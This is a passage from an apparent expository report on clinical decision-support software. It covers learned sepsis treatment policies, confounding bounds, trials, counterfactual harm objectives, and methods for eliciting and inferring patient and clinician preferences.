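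In 2025 another team published a policy for the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor, for patients in septic shock who are already receiving norepinephrine. They trained it on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 others. The policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, while doctors had given it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 micrograms per kg per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose treatment resembled the recommendations had 19% lower odds of dying in hospital, after adjustment for recorded differences between patients. In the CHEST Physician article *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality*, one clinician said that "outcomes are better when vasopressin is started earlier".

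A randomised trial published in November 2026 is evidence against that reading. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor any other outcome. The trial was probably VASSPR, which compared adding vasopressin at a lower and a higher fixed dose of norepinephrine. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and gives the lower dose as 0.1 micrograms per kg per minute.

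That result weakens the case for the learned policy but does not refute it. Much of the policy's advice was to start vasopressin sooner, and the benefit of starting sooner did not appear when researchers assigned the timing at random. However, the policy chose a different moment for each patient and typically waited for a higher dose than 0.1. HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock* also reports that patients did worse when doctors started vasopressin even earlier than the policy advised.

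VentPilot, a system published in October 2026 for choosing ventilator settings, has so far produced the same kind of evidence as the AI Clinician. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot's ventilator-free days were an association* (2026) explains that patients whose care more closely resembled VentPilot's recommendations spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a group of 283 and 3.1 more in a group of 1,011. Nobody had assigned these patients to receive the care it recommended. Its developers also used fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the results of following the policy. This doesn't require patients whose care matched the policy at every step, but the model has to extrapolate where doctors rarely did what the policy recommends.

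### Bounds for unmeasured confounding

When records may be missing something important, an analyst can calculate how wrong the estimate of a treatment's effect might be. Suppose 60% of similar patients received a treatment, and 80% of the treated patients survived, compared with 70% of the untreated patients. The apparent benefit is 10 percentage points.

With no assumptions, the untreated patients might all have survived with treatment, or none might have, so survival if everyone had received the treatment lies between 48% and 88%. By the same reasoning, survival if no one had received it lies between 28% and 88%. The effect of treatment on survival could be anything from a loss of 40 percentage points to a gain of 60. For a yes-or-no outcome, this range is always 100 points wide and always includes zero, so it can't show whether the treatment helps.

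To narrow the range, the analyst has to limit how different the two groups could be. Let d be the largest plausible gap between their survival rates if both had received the same treatment. Then

survival if everyone is treated = 80% ± 0.4d

survival if no one is treated = 70% ± 0.6d

treatment effect = 10 points ± d

If d is 5 points, the treatment improves survival by 5 to 15 points. If d is more than 10, the treatment might do harm.

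The decision maker's preferences determine how much uncertainty is acceptable. A patient who would accept the side effects for any gain in survival should take the treatment as long as d is below 10. A patient who wants a gain of at least 6 points can be sure of getting it only if d is below 4. If the software reports only a single estimate of 10 points, patients can't tell whether the uncertainty is small enough for them.

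The conclusion depends on the choice of d. One way to choose it is to leave out a factor the records contain, such as age or kidney function, and see how far the estimate moves. But the missing factor could matter more than any recorded one. In the hypothetical pneumonia hospital, more of the intensive care patients were severely ill, so their death rate would have been 24 points higher than the ward patients' even if all of them had been treated on the ward. With a difference that large, an estimated 10-point effect would not be reliable.

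Another version limits how much an unrecorded factor could change the odds of treatment. Suppose a patient appears to have a 50% chance of receiving the recommended dose, but a hidden factor could double or halve the odds. The true chance is then between 33% and 67%, and the weight in an off-policy evaluation is between 1.5 and 3 instead of exactly 2. Over 14 decisions, the largest possible weight is 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times the smallest. These simple bounds are most useful for single decisions, because over a long series they soon become too wide to help unless the analyst makes further assumptions.

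### Randomised trials

A randomised trial doesn't require guessing what doctors knew, because assignment is random. To test a recommender, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest giving it to randomly chosen clinicians and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. Randomising clinicians instead of patients makes it less likely that doctors will apply what they learned from the software to patients in the comparison group.

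Such a trial measures the effect of making the software available, which depends on both the quality of its advice and how clinicians respond to it. If outcomes do not improve, the advice may have been poor or clinicians may have ignored it. Using the trial to predict later outcomes also requires assuming that the two groups didn't influence each other and that later patients, usual care and the software will resemble those in the trial. An update that changes the recommendations can make the result out of date.

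Trials need many patients to detect modest benefits. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%, researchers need about 6,000 patients in each group, and more if they randomise clinicians or hospitals. With 2,050 patients and a mortality of around 40%, a trial can reliably detect a fall only if it is about 6 points or more. The vasopressin result therefore doesn't rule out a smaller benefit. Building the randomisation into medical-records software should make large trials easier to run. The Cleveland Clinic is testing this approach in a pilot that compares early and standard vasopressin and is planned for about 300 patients, according to FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock*.

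For a single decision, a designer may be able to use a trial that someone has already run. Suppose a trial of the heart drug randomised 1,000 patients like Elena and 1,000 like Farid, half of each to the drug. To evaluate a policy, the designer keeps only the patients whose random assignment matches what the policy would have recommended:

| Policy | Heart attacks in patients like Elena | Heart attacks in patients like Farid | Average |
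|---|---|---|---|
| Treat those at higher risk | 190 of 500 (treated) | 75 of 500 (untreated) | 26.5% |
| Treat those who gain more | 200 of 500 (untreated) | 25 of 500 (treated) | 22.5% |

Both policies treat the same number of people, but the second prevents four more heart attacks per 100 patients. This is off-policy evaluation without its main weakness, because the trial's designers set the probability of treatment and half of all patients received the treatment a given policy would recommend. The method assumes that the trial's patients resemble the ones the software will advise on and that the trial recorded the characteristics the software uses. It would be far less useful for the AI Clinician. A designer would need a trial that randomly varied both treatments every four hours, and even then almost no patient's treatment would match the policy throughout.

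## Objectives that compare the result with what might have been

A good enough trial shows how many patients survive under each treatment. Some decision makers also care about which patients survive. Many people think it is worse to give a drug that kills a patient who would have lived without it than to withhold the drug from a patient it would have saved. One patient dies in either case, so the two are equally bad under an objective based only on results.

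In the earlier hypothetical trial with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, the treatment may have harmed anywhere from none to 40% of the patients. A patient who wants only the best chance of recovery should take it either way. But a doctor who thinks that harming one patient outweighs helping another needs to know how many it harms, which the trial can't show.

### Standard and counterfactual utility

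A standard utility scores an option by its own result. A counterfactual utility also takes into account what the other options would have led to:

standard utility: u(a, yᵃ)

counterfactual utility: u(a, y⁰, y¹)

Here a is 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment, and y¹ and y⁰ are the patient's potential outcomes with and without treatment. If the outcome is survival, there are four kinds of patient. The last column below uses a counterfactual utility in which killing a patient is w times as bad as failing to save one.

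| Without treatment | With treatment | Gain from treating, standard | Gain from treating, counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives | Lives | 0 | 0 |
| Dies | Lives | 1 | 1 |
| Lives | Dies | −1 | −w |
| Dies | Dies | 0 | 0 |

Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2024), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, use an objective of this kind to express the medical maxim "do no harm". It favours treatment when P(saved) is greater than w × P(killed). Since the average effect on survival is P(saved) − P(killed), this is the same as

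average effect > (w − 1) × P(killed)

If w is 1, the right-hand side is zero and the decision depends only on the average effect. If w is larger, the decision also depends on how many patients the treatment kills who would otherwise have lived.

Such an objective can distinguish between treatments that a standard one ranks equally. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) compares two treatments with the same average effect. The first harms nobody, but the second kills some patients who would have recovered untreated, amounting to 10% of all patients. For example, half of all patients might recover untreated, and the first treatment might cure 60% of the others. The second might cure 80% of all patients and give the remaining 20% a fatal allergic reaction, when half of that 20% would have recovered untreated. Survival is 80% with either treatment, but many doctors would prefer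 the first.

### The Russian roulette example

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, show how this kind of objective can go wrong. A player has to fire a gun with one bullet in six chambers, but may switch to a gun with one bullet in seven. Switching lowers the chance of death from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two guns' results are independent, the probabilities are:

| | Lives with the seven-chamber gun | Dies with the seven-chamber gun |
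|---|---|---|
| Lives with the six-chamber gun | 30/42 | 5/42 |
| Dies with the six-chamber gun | 6/42 | 1/42 |

Switching therefore saves the player with probability 6/42 and kills the player with probability 5/42. If such a killing counts double, the expected gain from switching is

6/42 − 2 × 5/42 = −4/42

This is negative, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. The result is the same for any weight above 1.2. Among 42,000 players, 7,000 would die with the six-chamber gun and 6,000 with the other, so following this advice would cause 1,000 more deaths.

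Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the choice can look reasonable in another setting with the same numbers. Suppose 5/6 of defendants avoid rearrest if a judge simply releases them, and 6/7 avoid it if the judge demands cash bail. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%, and a judge might well decide against it. But the judge's reluctance may come from the burden of bail itself, which falls on every defendant. A standard utility can subtract a fixed amount for that burden. If that amount exceeds 1/42 of the value of preventing a rearrest, the standard utility favors release without considering counterfactual outcomes.

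Gelman and Mikhaeil don't reject the objective in every case either. They imagine a snakebite antidote that fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new antidote that fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities match those of the guns, but switching antidotes would kill particular people whom the old one would have saved. Preferring the current treatment is easier to defend here than in the roulette example, where switching guns harms nobody in particular.

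They therefore propose treating potential outcomes as random when the treatment itself involves chance. Each player then has a probability of survival with each gun instead of a fixed result, and the extra weight applies only if that probability falls. Switching guns raises the probability by 1/42 for everyone, so the player should switch.

Koch and colleagues object that this method doesn't give a unique answer. If y is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the gain from switching is (1 − y⁰) × y¹ − 2 × y⁰ × (1 − y¹). Putting the survival probabilities into this formula gives −4/42 again. They also prove that, with two options and under mild conditions, there is always a standard objective that leads to the same recommendations as the new method, so the special weight on killing no longer matters.

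The weight given to losses can still matter if a treatment affects some kinds of patient differently from others. Suppose a drug raises survival from 50% to 70% in half of patients and lowers it from 50% to 40% in the other half. Survival rises by 5 points on average, but a doctor who gives losses more than twice the weight of gains would not prescribe the drug to everyone. A doctor who can tell the two kinds of patient apart would treat only those who benefit, but if nobody can tell them apart, a trial will not reveal that the drug affects them differently.

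### The dispute over individual harm

In *Personalized Decision Making*, Mueller and Pearl (2022) argue for using individual counterfactuals. Their argument depends on three claims, all of which their critics dispute: that each patient has a definite outcome under each option, that a decision maker may care about both outcomes, and that data can reveal enough about those outcomes to improve decisions.

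Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, argue that the pair of outcomes doesn't really exist unless the world is completely deterministic. Recovery can depend on events after treatment, such as whether the patient catches another infection, so there may be no fact about what would have happened. Koch and colleagues reply that their mathematics works whether each patient's outcomes are fixed or random, because it uses only their joint probabilities. That reply leaves open where those probabilities would come from. Independence is a reasonable assumption for the two guns because nothing links their spins, but the results of two drugs in the same body are probably linked, and nobody knows how closely.

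Dawid and Senn's main objection is ethical. In their example, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without it. Treating everyone gives more recoveries than any other rule could, so an objective that recommends against treatment leads to 28 fewer recoveries for every 100 patients. This argument assumes that the number of recoveries is the right goal, which the two sides dispute.

According to Strzalecki (2026), in *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, Mueller and Pearl concede that a policymaker must weigh the two kinds of death equally, but hold that an individual may weigh them differently. Most patients would seem to have little reason to do so. Before treatment, they don't know whether the drug would save or kill them, and giving extra weight to deaths the drug causes can only lower their chance of survival.

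Doctors have a clearer motive because they may feel responsible for a death they caused. Strzalecki adds a legal motive: a family may find it easier to sue when a patient dies after treatment than when a patient dies untreated. If the designer sets the weight to reflect the doctor's conscience or the hospital's legal risk, the software's advice can diverge from the objective of a patient who mainly wants to live.

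In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a doctor chooses an option with a worse expected result for patients like this one. A trial can measure interventionist harm, and they argue that medical ethics often relies on it. When a trial finds two treatments equally good on average, a doctor may properly prescribe either, even though each may harm some patients whom the other would have helped.

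The maxim "first, do no harm" gives little guidance. *The Application Matters* (Mikhaeil, 2026) notes that it is not in the Hippocratic Oath and that one history traces it to the seventeenth-century physician Thomas Sydenham. A related ancient text tells doctors "to help, or at least to do no harm", which Mikhaeil reads as a commitment to each patient, not as a formula for weighing deaths. This weakens the argument from tradition, although someone could hold the preference without appealing to tradition.

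### Combining trials with records of patients' choices

For a designer, the most useful claim in *Personalized Decision Making* is that records of ordinary care can help show whether a drug with no average effect does nothing to anyone or helps some people and harms just as many. Suppose that in a trial, 50% of patients survive with the drug and 50% without it. In ordinary care, half of patients choose the drug, and 70% survive in both groups. If the drug did nothing, 50% would survive whatever people chose. It must therefore save at least 20% of patients, and since its average effect is zero, it must also kill at least 20%.

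Sarvet and Stensrud show that a standard objective can use the same information, because a patient's choice helps to predict the drug's effect. In the trial, 50% of all patients survived with the drug. Of the half who would have chosen it, 70% survive with it, so only 30% of the other half can. The same arithmetic for survival without the drug completes the table:

| | Survival with the drug | Survival without it |
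|---|---|---|
| Patients who would choose the drug | 70% | 30% |
| Patients who would decline it | 30% | 70% |

The drug should go to the patients who would choose it, which doesn't require anyone to decide whether killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that records of ordinary care improve decisions under a standard objective exactly when those records raise the lower limit on harm.

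This is a reason for software to ask what the doctor or patient would choose before it gives advice. The calculation requires that the trial and the records cover the same kind of patient, and that patients in ordinary care received what they or their doctors chose. Dawid and Senn think such conditions will almost never hold in practice.

### Choosing the default

To say that a treatment harmed someone, a decision maker needs a default to compare it with. Strzalecki imagines a drug from 1926 that saves 10% of patients and a drug from 2026 that saves 20%. If their results are independent, switching to the new drug saves 18% of patients whom the old one would not have saved and kills 8% whom it would have. A doctor who weighs killing a patient three times as heavily as saving one would therefore keep the old drug. If the more effective drug had come first, the same doctor would prescribe it,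 so the recommendation depends on the order in which chemists discovered the drugs.

There may be good reasons to prefer an older drug, such as better evidence about its long-term side effects, but Strzalecki argues that the designer should model those reasons directly. He accepts that "no treatment" may be a more meaningful default. Even that default can be unclear, because a patient who leaves without a prescription might buy the old drug over the counter.

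Comparing three options in pairs can produce a cycle, in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) gives a hypothetical example involving patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet causing illness.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die, 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/2 recover with side effects |
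| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, 1/6 recover without side effects |

From worst to best, the possible results are death, extensive resistance, multidrug resistance, latent infection, recovery with side effects and full recovery. If the results under the three options are independent, strong antibiotics give a better result than no treatment 58% of the time, weak antibiotics give a better result than strong ones 58% of the time, and no treatment gives a better result than weak antibiotics 69% of the time. Software that always switched to an option more likely to improve the result than worsen it would therefore cycle through all three without settling on one.

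Koch and colleagues, including Strzalecki, respond that this splits one decision into three. An objective that scores all the options together always ranks them consistently, which avoids the circle, but the designer still has to choose how to score them. Suppose each option's score is its chance of doing better than the default minus its chance of doing worse. If the default is no treatment, strong antibiotics rank first and weak ones last, but if the default is strong antibiotics, weak ones rank first and no treatment ranks last.

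Gelman and Mikhaeil also argued that counterfactual utilities violate the axioms that support expected utility. Koch and colleagues prove that these utilities satisfy the axioms if the decision maker's preferences cover all the potential outcomes, but can violate them if the preferences cover only the results that occur. A standard utility requires the further axiom that two situations are equally good if the decision and the probabilities of its results are the same in both, whatever would have happened under the other options. People can reject this axiom and still be consistent, although their objective may not be a good one. People who accept it should use a standard utility.

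### Objectives that no trial can check

A decision maker who is certain about a counterfactual objective may still be unable to find out which option serves it. In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2025) prove when data can show which option does. They score decisions by a loss, so lower is better. They also assume strong ignorability, which means that among patients who look alike in the data, treatment was as good as random and every patient could have received any option. An ideal randomised trial meets both conditions.

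A loss is additive if it has this form:

loss(a, y⁰, y¹) = f₀(a, y⁰) + f₁(a, y¹) + g(y⁰, y¹)

f₀ and f₁ each depend on the decision and only one potential outcome. g can depend on both outcomes but not on the decision, so it cancels when a designer compares two options. Koch and Imai proved that, under strong ignorability, the difference in expected loss between any two ways of choosing is identified if and only if the loss is additive.

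A trial is enough to calculate the average of any term that involves a single outcome, but not of a term that combines both outcomes with the decision.

For a yes-or-no treatment, a designer can use the four kinds of patient in the first table to check whether the loss is additive. It is additive if the total gain from treating the two kinds whose survival doesn't depend on treatment equals the total gain from treating the other two. For the "do no harm" objective, these totals are 0 and 1 − w, which are equal only if w is 1. Any extra weight on killing therefore makes the objective impossible to check in general, even with a perfect trial. In the trial with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, when harm counts double, treating 100 patients is worth +20 if it helps 20 and harms nobody, but −20 if it helps 60 and harms 40. The trial results fit both cases, and enrolling more patients would not show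 which is right.

Additive losses avoid this problem, but Koch and Imai prove that with only two options, every additive loss leads to the same recommendations as some standard objective. Suppose a doctor wants to penalise treating patients who would have survived anyway. The expected penalty depends only on the survival rate without treatment, which a trial can estimate. A standard objective that gives extra credit, equal to the penalty, when an untreated patient survives would lead to the same recommendations.

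With three or more options, it may not. Suppose a patient can have no treatment, a standard treatment or a more invasive experimental one. The doctor assigns a loss of 1 to a death and adds 0.2 for each less invasive option that would have kept the patient alive.

| Option | Survival | Loss from deaths | Penalty for overtreatment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
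| Standard treatment | 70% | 0.30 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Experimental treatment | 80% | 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.24 | 0.44 |

The experimental treatment has the fewest deaths, but the standard treatment has the lowest total loss. A trial with three groups would provide every number in the table. No standard loss can reproduce this objective in general, because the experimental treatment's score depends on how well the standard treatment works. In this example, the penalty leads to 10 more deaths per 100 patients, so a designer should ask patients as well as doctors whether they want it.

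### What bounds can still offer

When the loss is not additive, a trial can still limit how many patients a treatment could have harmed. If p₁ is the recovery rate with treatment and p₀ is the rate without it,

smallest possible share harmed = p₀ − p₁, or 0 if this is negative

largest possible share harmed = the smaller of p₀ and 1 − p₁

In Dawid and Senn's example, the treatment harms between 0% and 21% of patients and has an average effect of 28 points. Treatment is therefore certain to be the better option for anyone whose weight on harm is below 1 + 28/21, or 2.33. In the trial with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, the limit is 1.5. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) makes the same kind of calculation for a treatment decision and finds that one further assumption can settle a choice that the bounds leave open.

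If the treatment helps on average and the trial is the only evidence, these bounds can sometimes show that treatment is right but never that it is wrong, because it may have harmed nobody. Above the limit, the recommendation depends on how the designer deals with what the trial can't show. For the trial with recovery rates of 60% and 40%, four possible approaches give these results:

| Designer's approach | Software recommends treatment if the weight on harm is |
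|---|---|
| Assume that the treatment harms nobody | Any value |
| Assume that outcomes with and without treatment are independent | Below 2.25 |
| Minimise the largest possible regret | Below 2 |
| Treat only if treatment is certain to be better | Below 1.5 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues choose treatments by minimising the largest possible regret, where regret is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one. A doctor with a weight of 1.8 would receive advice to treat under three of these approaches but not the fourth. Strzalecki points out that the designer cannot determine which approach to use from the data or the weight.

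Better predictions can make the choice less important. Suppose half the patients in the trial have a marker in their blood. Of the patients with the marker, 90% recover with treatment and 30% without it. Of the others, 30% recover with treatment and 50% without it. The overall rates are still 60% and 40%, but the treatment can harm at most 10% of patients with the marker, so treating them is right for any weight below 7. Patients without the marker should not be treated, because the treatment makes them worse off on average. Almost everyone in the dispute would give the same advice.

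A designer may also be able to replace the objective with one that a trial can check. Doctors can often distinguish a fatal allergic reaction from a death caused by the disease. If the trial records the cause of death, a standard utility can give extra weight to deaths from the drug. This objective differs from the original because it also counts patients who would have died anyway. In the earlier example, 20% of patients die from the reaction, but only half of them would have recovered untreated. However, researchers can count these deaths, and patients can say how much worse they consider them than deaths from the disease.

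If the decision maker still prefers the original objective, the software can report the limit and ask whether their weight is below it. In the trial with rates of 60% and 40%, the limit is 1.5. For weights above that, the trial alone cannot show whether a recommendation diverges from the objective, so the software should give the range of possible harm and state any assumption behind its advice.

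## Learning what patients and clinicians want

To set a threshold, a designer has to know how bad the patient considers each result. Asking doctors is unreliable because they often misjudge what patients want. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) reports that doctors believed 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy rated living as long as possible as a top priority, when the actual figure was 59%.

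Mistakes about what a patient wants are hard to notice afterwards. Mulley and his co-authors imagine Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure who agrees to a mastectomy for breast cancer on her doctor's advice. She regrets the operation after talking to a friend who chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else before the cancer mattered. Susan's medical records show a correct diagnosis and routine surgery, so a model trained on them would treat her operation as an example to follow.

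Doctors sometimes judge patients' preferences accurately. In *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*, physicians predicted which treatments patients with HIV would prefer, and their predictions largely matched what patients had chosen in an earlier survey. When doctors and patients do differ, the direction of the difference varies. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments*, a review, found that patients valued the health benefit more than physicians did and would accept a greater risk of side effects to get it. A designer therefore can't apply one standard correction to doctors' estimates.

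### What patients choose when they know more

Patients' first answers may rest on mistakes too. In one American study that Mulley and his co-authors cite, nearly 90% of patients with stable heart disease believed that a procedure to widen their arteries would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite firm evidence that it would not.

A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options and helps people work out what matters most to them. In a British trial, 48% of women with abnormal menstrual bleeding had surgery under usual care, compared with 38% of those who used a decision aid and discussed their preferences in an interview. In a Toronto trial, a decision aid reduced the share of patients with stable angina who preferred surgery from 75% to 58%.

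These trials do not establish that informed patients generally want less surgery. Mulley and his co-authors chose them as examples, and two of the three authors had financial ties to organisations that produce or distribute decision aids. In *Patient decision support interventions for candidates considering elective surgeries* (2023), Cheng, Bansback and colleagues pooled 58 trials with 14,981 adults. Overall, people who received decision support chose the more invasive treatment 0.97 times as often as those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect varied with the type of operation.

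The overall rate of a treatment can stay the same even when many patients change their decisions. If 10 patients in 100 decide against surgery and 10 others decide to have it, the rate of surgery doesn't change, but 20 people get a different treatment. The trials that assessed decision quality suggest that something like this happens. In the same review, people with decision support were about twice as likely to make a decision that met the trials' standards.

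The Cochrane review by Stacey, Lewis and colleagues (2024), *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, is much larger, with 209 trials and 107,698 participants. People who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, and 1.94 times as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks. The first result is less certain because only 21 of the trials measured it.

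Decision aids made no difference to regret, which seems odd if they helped so many people choose better. This may be because people rarely regret a treatment when they don't know about the alternative. Susan felt no regret until she spoke to her friend. A hospital that surveys patients about regret may therefore miss many cases in which its software recommended the wrong treatment for the patient.

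### Asking patients directly

Researchers have several ways to turn a patient's preferences into numbers. In a standard gamble, the patient chooses between living with an illness for certain and a gamble that brings either full health or immediate death. The researcher changes the odds until the patient finds the two options equally attractive. Suppose Grace has a heart condition that leaves her breathless, and she finds them equally attractive when the gamble offers a 95% chance of full health. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1, her condition scores 0.95.

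This method assumes that people weigh probabilities exactly as stated, and many don't. If a 5% risk of death feels to Grace like a 10% risk, she really values life with her condition at 0.90, and the gamble understates how bad she finds her illness.

A time trade-off avoids probabilities. The researcher asks Grace how many years of full health would be as good as ten years with her condition. If she says eight, the condition scores 8/10, or 0.80. That score may be too low, because the two years she gives up come at the end, and she may care less about distant years than about the next few. If each of the last two years matters half as much to her as an earlier one, the ten years with her condition count as only nine, while the eight healthy years still count as eight. The true score is then 8/9, or 0.89. Other people refuse to give up any time, perhaps because they want to see a grandchild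 grow up, so they appear not to mind an illness that makes them miserable.

These distortions can change a recommendation. Suppose an operation would cure Grace if she survived it, but it kills 10% of patients, which gives it a score of 0.90. Her true score is about 0.90, so the choice is almost a tie. But software that used the score from her standard gamble (0.95) would advise against the operation, and software that used the score from her time trade-off (0.80) would recommend it.

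Both methods weigh only two things against each other. A discrete choice experiment can include more. Fifer, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment of preferences in the treatment of multiple myeloma*, used one to compare patients with this blood cancer, their carers, physicians and nurses. Participants chose repeatedly between a hypothetical treatment A and treatment B, which differed in their benefits and risks. From many such choices, a researcher can estimate a score for each feature, usually with a model of this form:

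probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)))

V is the sum of a treatment's feature scores. If each month of survival scores 0.1 and severe nausea scores −0.6, people will, on average, give up six months of survival to avoid the nausea. Treatment A, with 12 months of survival and severe nausea, totals 0.6. Treatment B, with 8 months and no nausea, totals 0.8, so the model predicts that 45% of people will choose A.

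People answering a survey don't have to live with the result, and some simplify the task by looking at only one feature. The answers also depend on which features the researcher included. If an experiment leaves out travel to the hospital, participants can't show that they care about it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment*, found 115 features across 18 experiments, or about six per experiment.

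The bigger limitation for decision support is that these experiments usually describe groups. If patients would give up an average of six months to avoid nausea, some might give up only one month and others eleven. *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects*, a study of breast cancer, mentions only a few attempts to build such an experiment into a decision aid for individuals, including one for knee replacement and one for early rheumatoid arthritis.

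Often the software doesn't need a precise score. Antibiotics are the better choice for a patient with a 30% risk of infection if a missed infection is more than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as needless treatment. Anna's ratio is nine and Ben's is one, so a rough answer from each would be enough to choose a treatment. The software could work out the ratio at which its advice changes and ask only whether the patient's ratio is above or below it. A language model might not act on the answer, though.

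### Inferring preferences from choices

Asking people what they want takes time, but designers can also infer it from the millions of choices that hospitals already have on record. Economists call preferences inferred from choices "revealed preferences", and machine learning researchers call inferring someone's goals from their behaviour "inverse reinforcement learning". Both approaches usually assume that people choose well, or at least that their mistakes are random.

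A doctor who only just decides to give a patient antibiotics might believe that the risk of infection is 20% and that missing an infection is four times as bad as treating needlessly. The doctor might instead believe that the risk is 50% and that the two errors are equally bad. The risk above which treatment is worthwhile is 20% in the first case and 50% in the second, so the decision is consistent with either set of beliefs.

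In terms of odds, the doctor treats when

(believed odds of infection) × (harm of a missed case ÷ harm of needless treatment) > 1

A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, so the first doctor's product is 1/4 × 4 = 1. The second doctor's product is 1 × 1 = 1, and we can infer only the product from the choice.

Watching the doctor treat more patients may not help. If the second doctor always believes the odds are four times their true value, the two doctors will make the same decision for every patient, even though they need different advice. For a patient whose true risk is 30%, both would prescribe antibiotics, but only the first doctor's objective calls for them. The second doctor would prescribe them only because of overestimating the risk.

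To tell the two apart, a designer could ask for the doctor's risk estimate before each decision, or show both doctors an accurate estimate of 30%. If they believe it, the first will still treat and the second won't.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a much more general result. It describes a person by a reward function, which scores what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns those wants into actions and includes every bias and mistake. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. So even an observer who could predict everything a doctor would do could not work out what the doctor wants without assumptions about how the doctor reasons.

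For example, all of these explanations fit a doctor's behaviour perfectly:

| What the doctor wants | How the doctor reasons |
|---|---|
| Patients' recovery | Fairly well, with some human biases |
| To do exactly what the doctor in fact does | Perfectly |
| Nothing | By a fixed rule that ignores goals |
| The opposite of patients' recovery | So badly that every choice works against that goal |

Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. The last explanation is about as simple as the first, because the program for the first only needs to be changed to reverse both the goal and the reasoning. The second and third are among the simplest possible, since they do little more than restate the behaviour. The first has to specify each human bias and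 its strength, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that it is more complex than those two.

The result doesn't make the task hopeless, since people infer one another's wishes all the time. It implies that they do so using shared assumptions that don't come from observation alone, such as that doctors generally want their patients to recover. Surveys need assumptions too, because answering a question is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's accounts of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

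Whether a designer infers a ratio of four to one or one to one depends on subtle assumptions, such as how accurately doctors judge risk. These are harder to get right than the assumption that doctors want patients to get well, which no designer of medical software would seriously question.

### Separating skill from preference

Researchers can partly make this distinction with the right data. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2021), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied 3,199 radiologists who read about 4.7 million chest X-rays in the emergency departments of the US veterans' health system. The radiologist on duty usually read the next X-ray, so similar patients went to different radiologists almost at random.

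For each radiologist, researchers calculated the share of patients who were diagnosed with pneumonia and the share who went home without a diagnosis but returned with pneumonia within ten days. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also missed more cases. If radiologists differed only in how much they disliked missing a case, those who diagnosed more patients would have missed fewer.

A small hypothetical example shows why this matters. Two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have pneumonia.

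| | Diagnosed | Correct diagnoses | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First radiologist | 90 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Second radiologist | 120 | 35 | 85 | 15 |

The second radiologist does worse on both kinds of error, which a difference in preferences can't explain. But a designer who saw only the "diagnosed" column might conclude that the second radiologist is more worried about missing pneumonia.

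Chan and his co-authors then fitted a model in which each radiologist has a level of skill and a ratio for how heavily they weigh a missed case against a false alarm. The average ratio was 6.7 to 1, which implies a threshold of about 13%. Between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the ratio ranged only from 5.6 to 7.9. These radiologists gave missed cases far less weight than Autor and his co-authors did in their X-ray experiments, which assumed a ratio of 99 to 1.

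In simulations, giving all radiologists the same skill reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and the variation in missed cases by 78%. Giving them the same preferences reduced the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and had no significant effect on missed cases. Skill also influenced where radiologists set their thresholds. A radiologist who can't read an X-ray clearly and considers a missed case much worse than a false alarm has good reason to diagnose more patients. Imposing one threshold on everyone made the simulated results worse overall.

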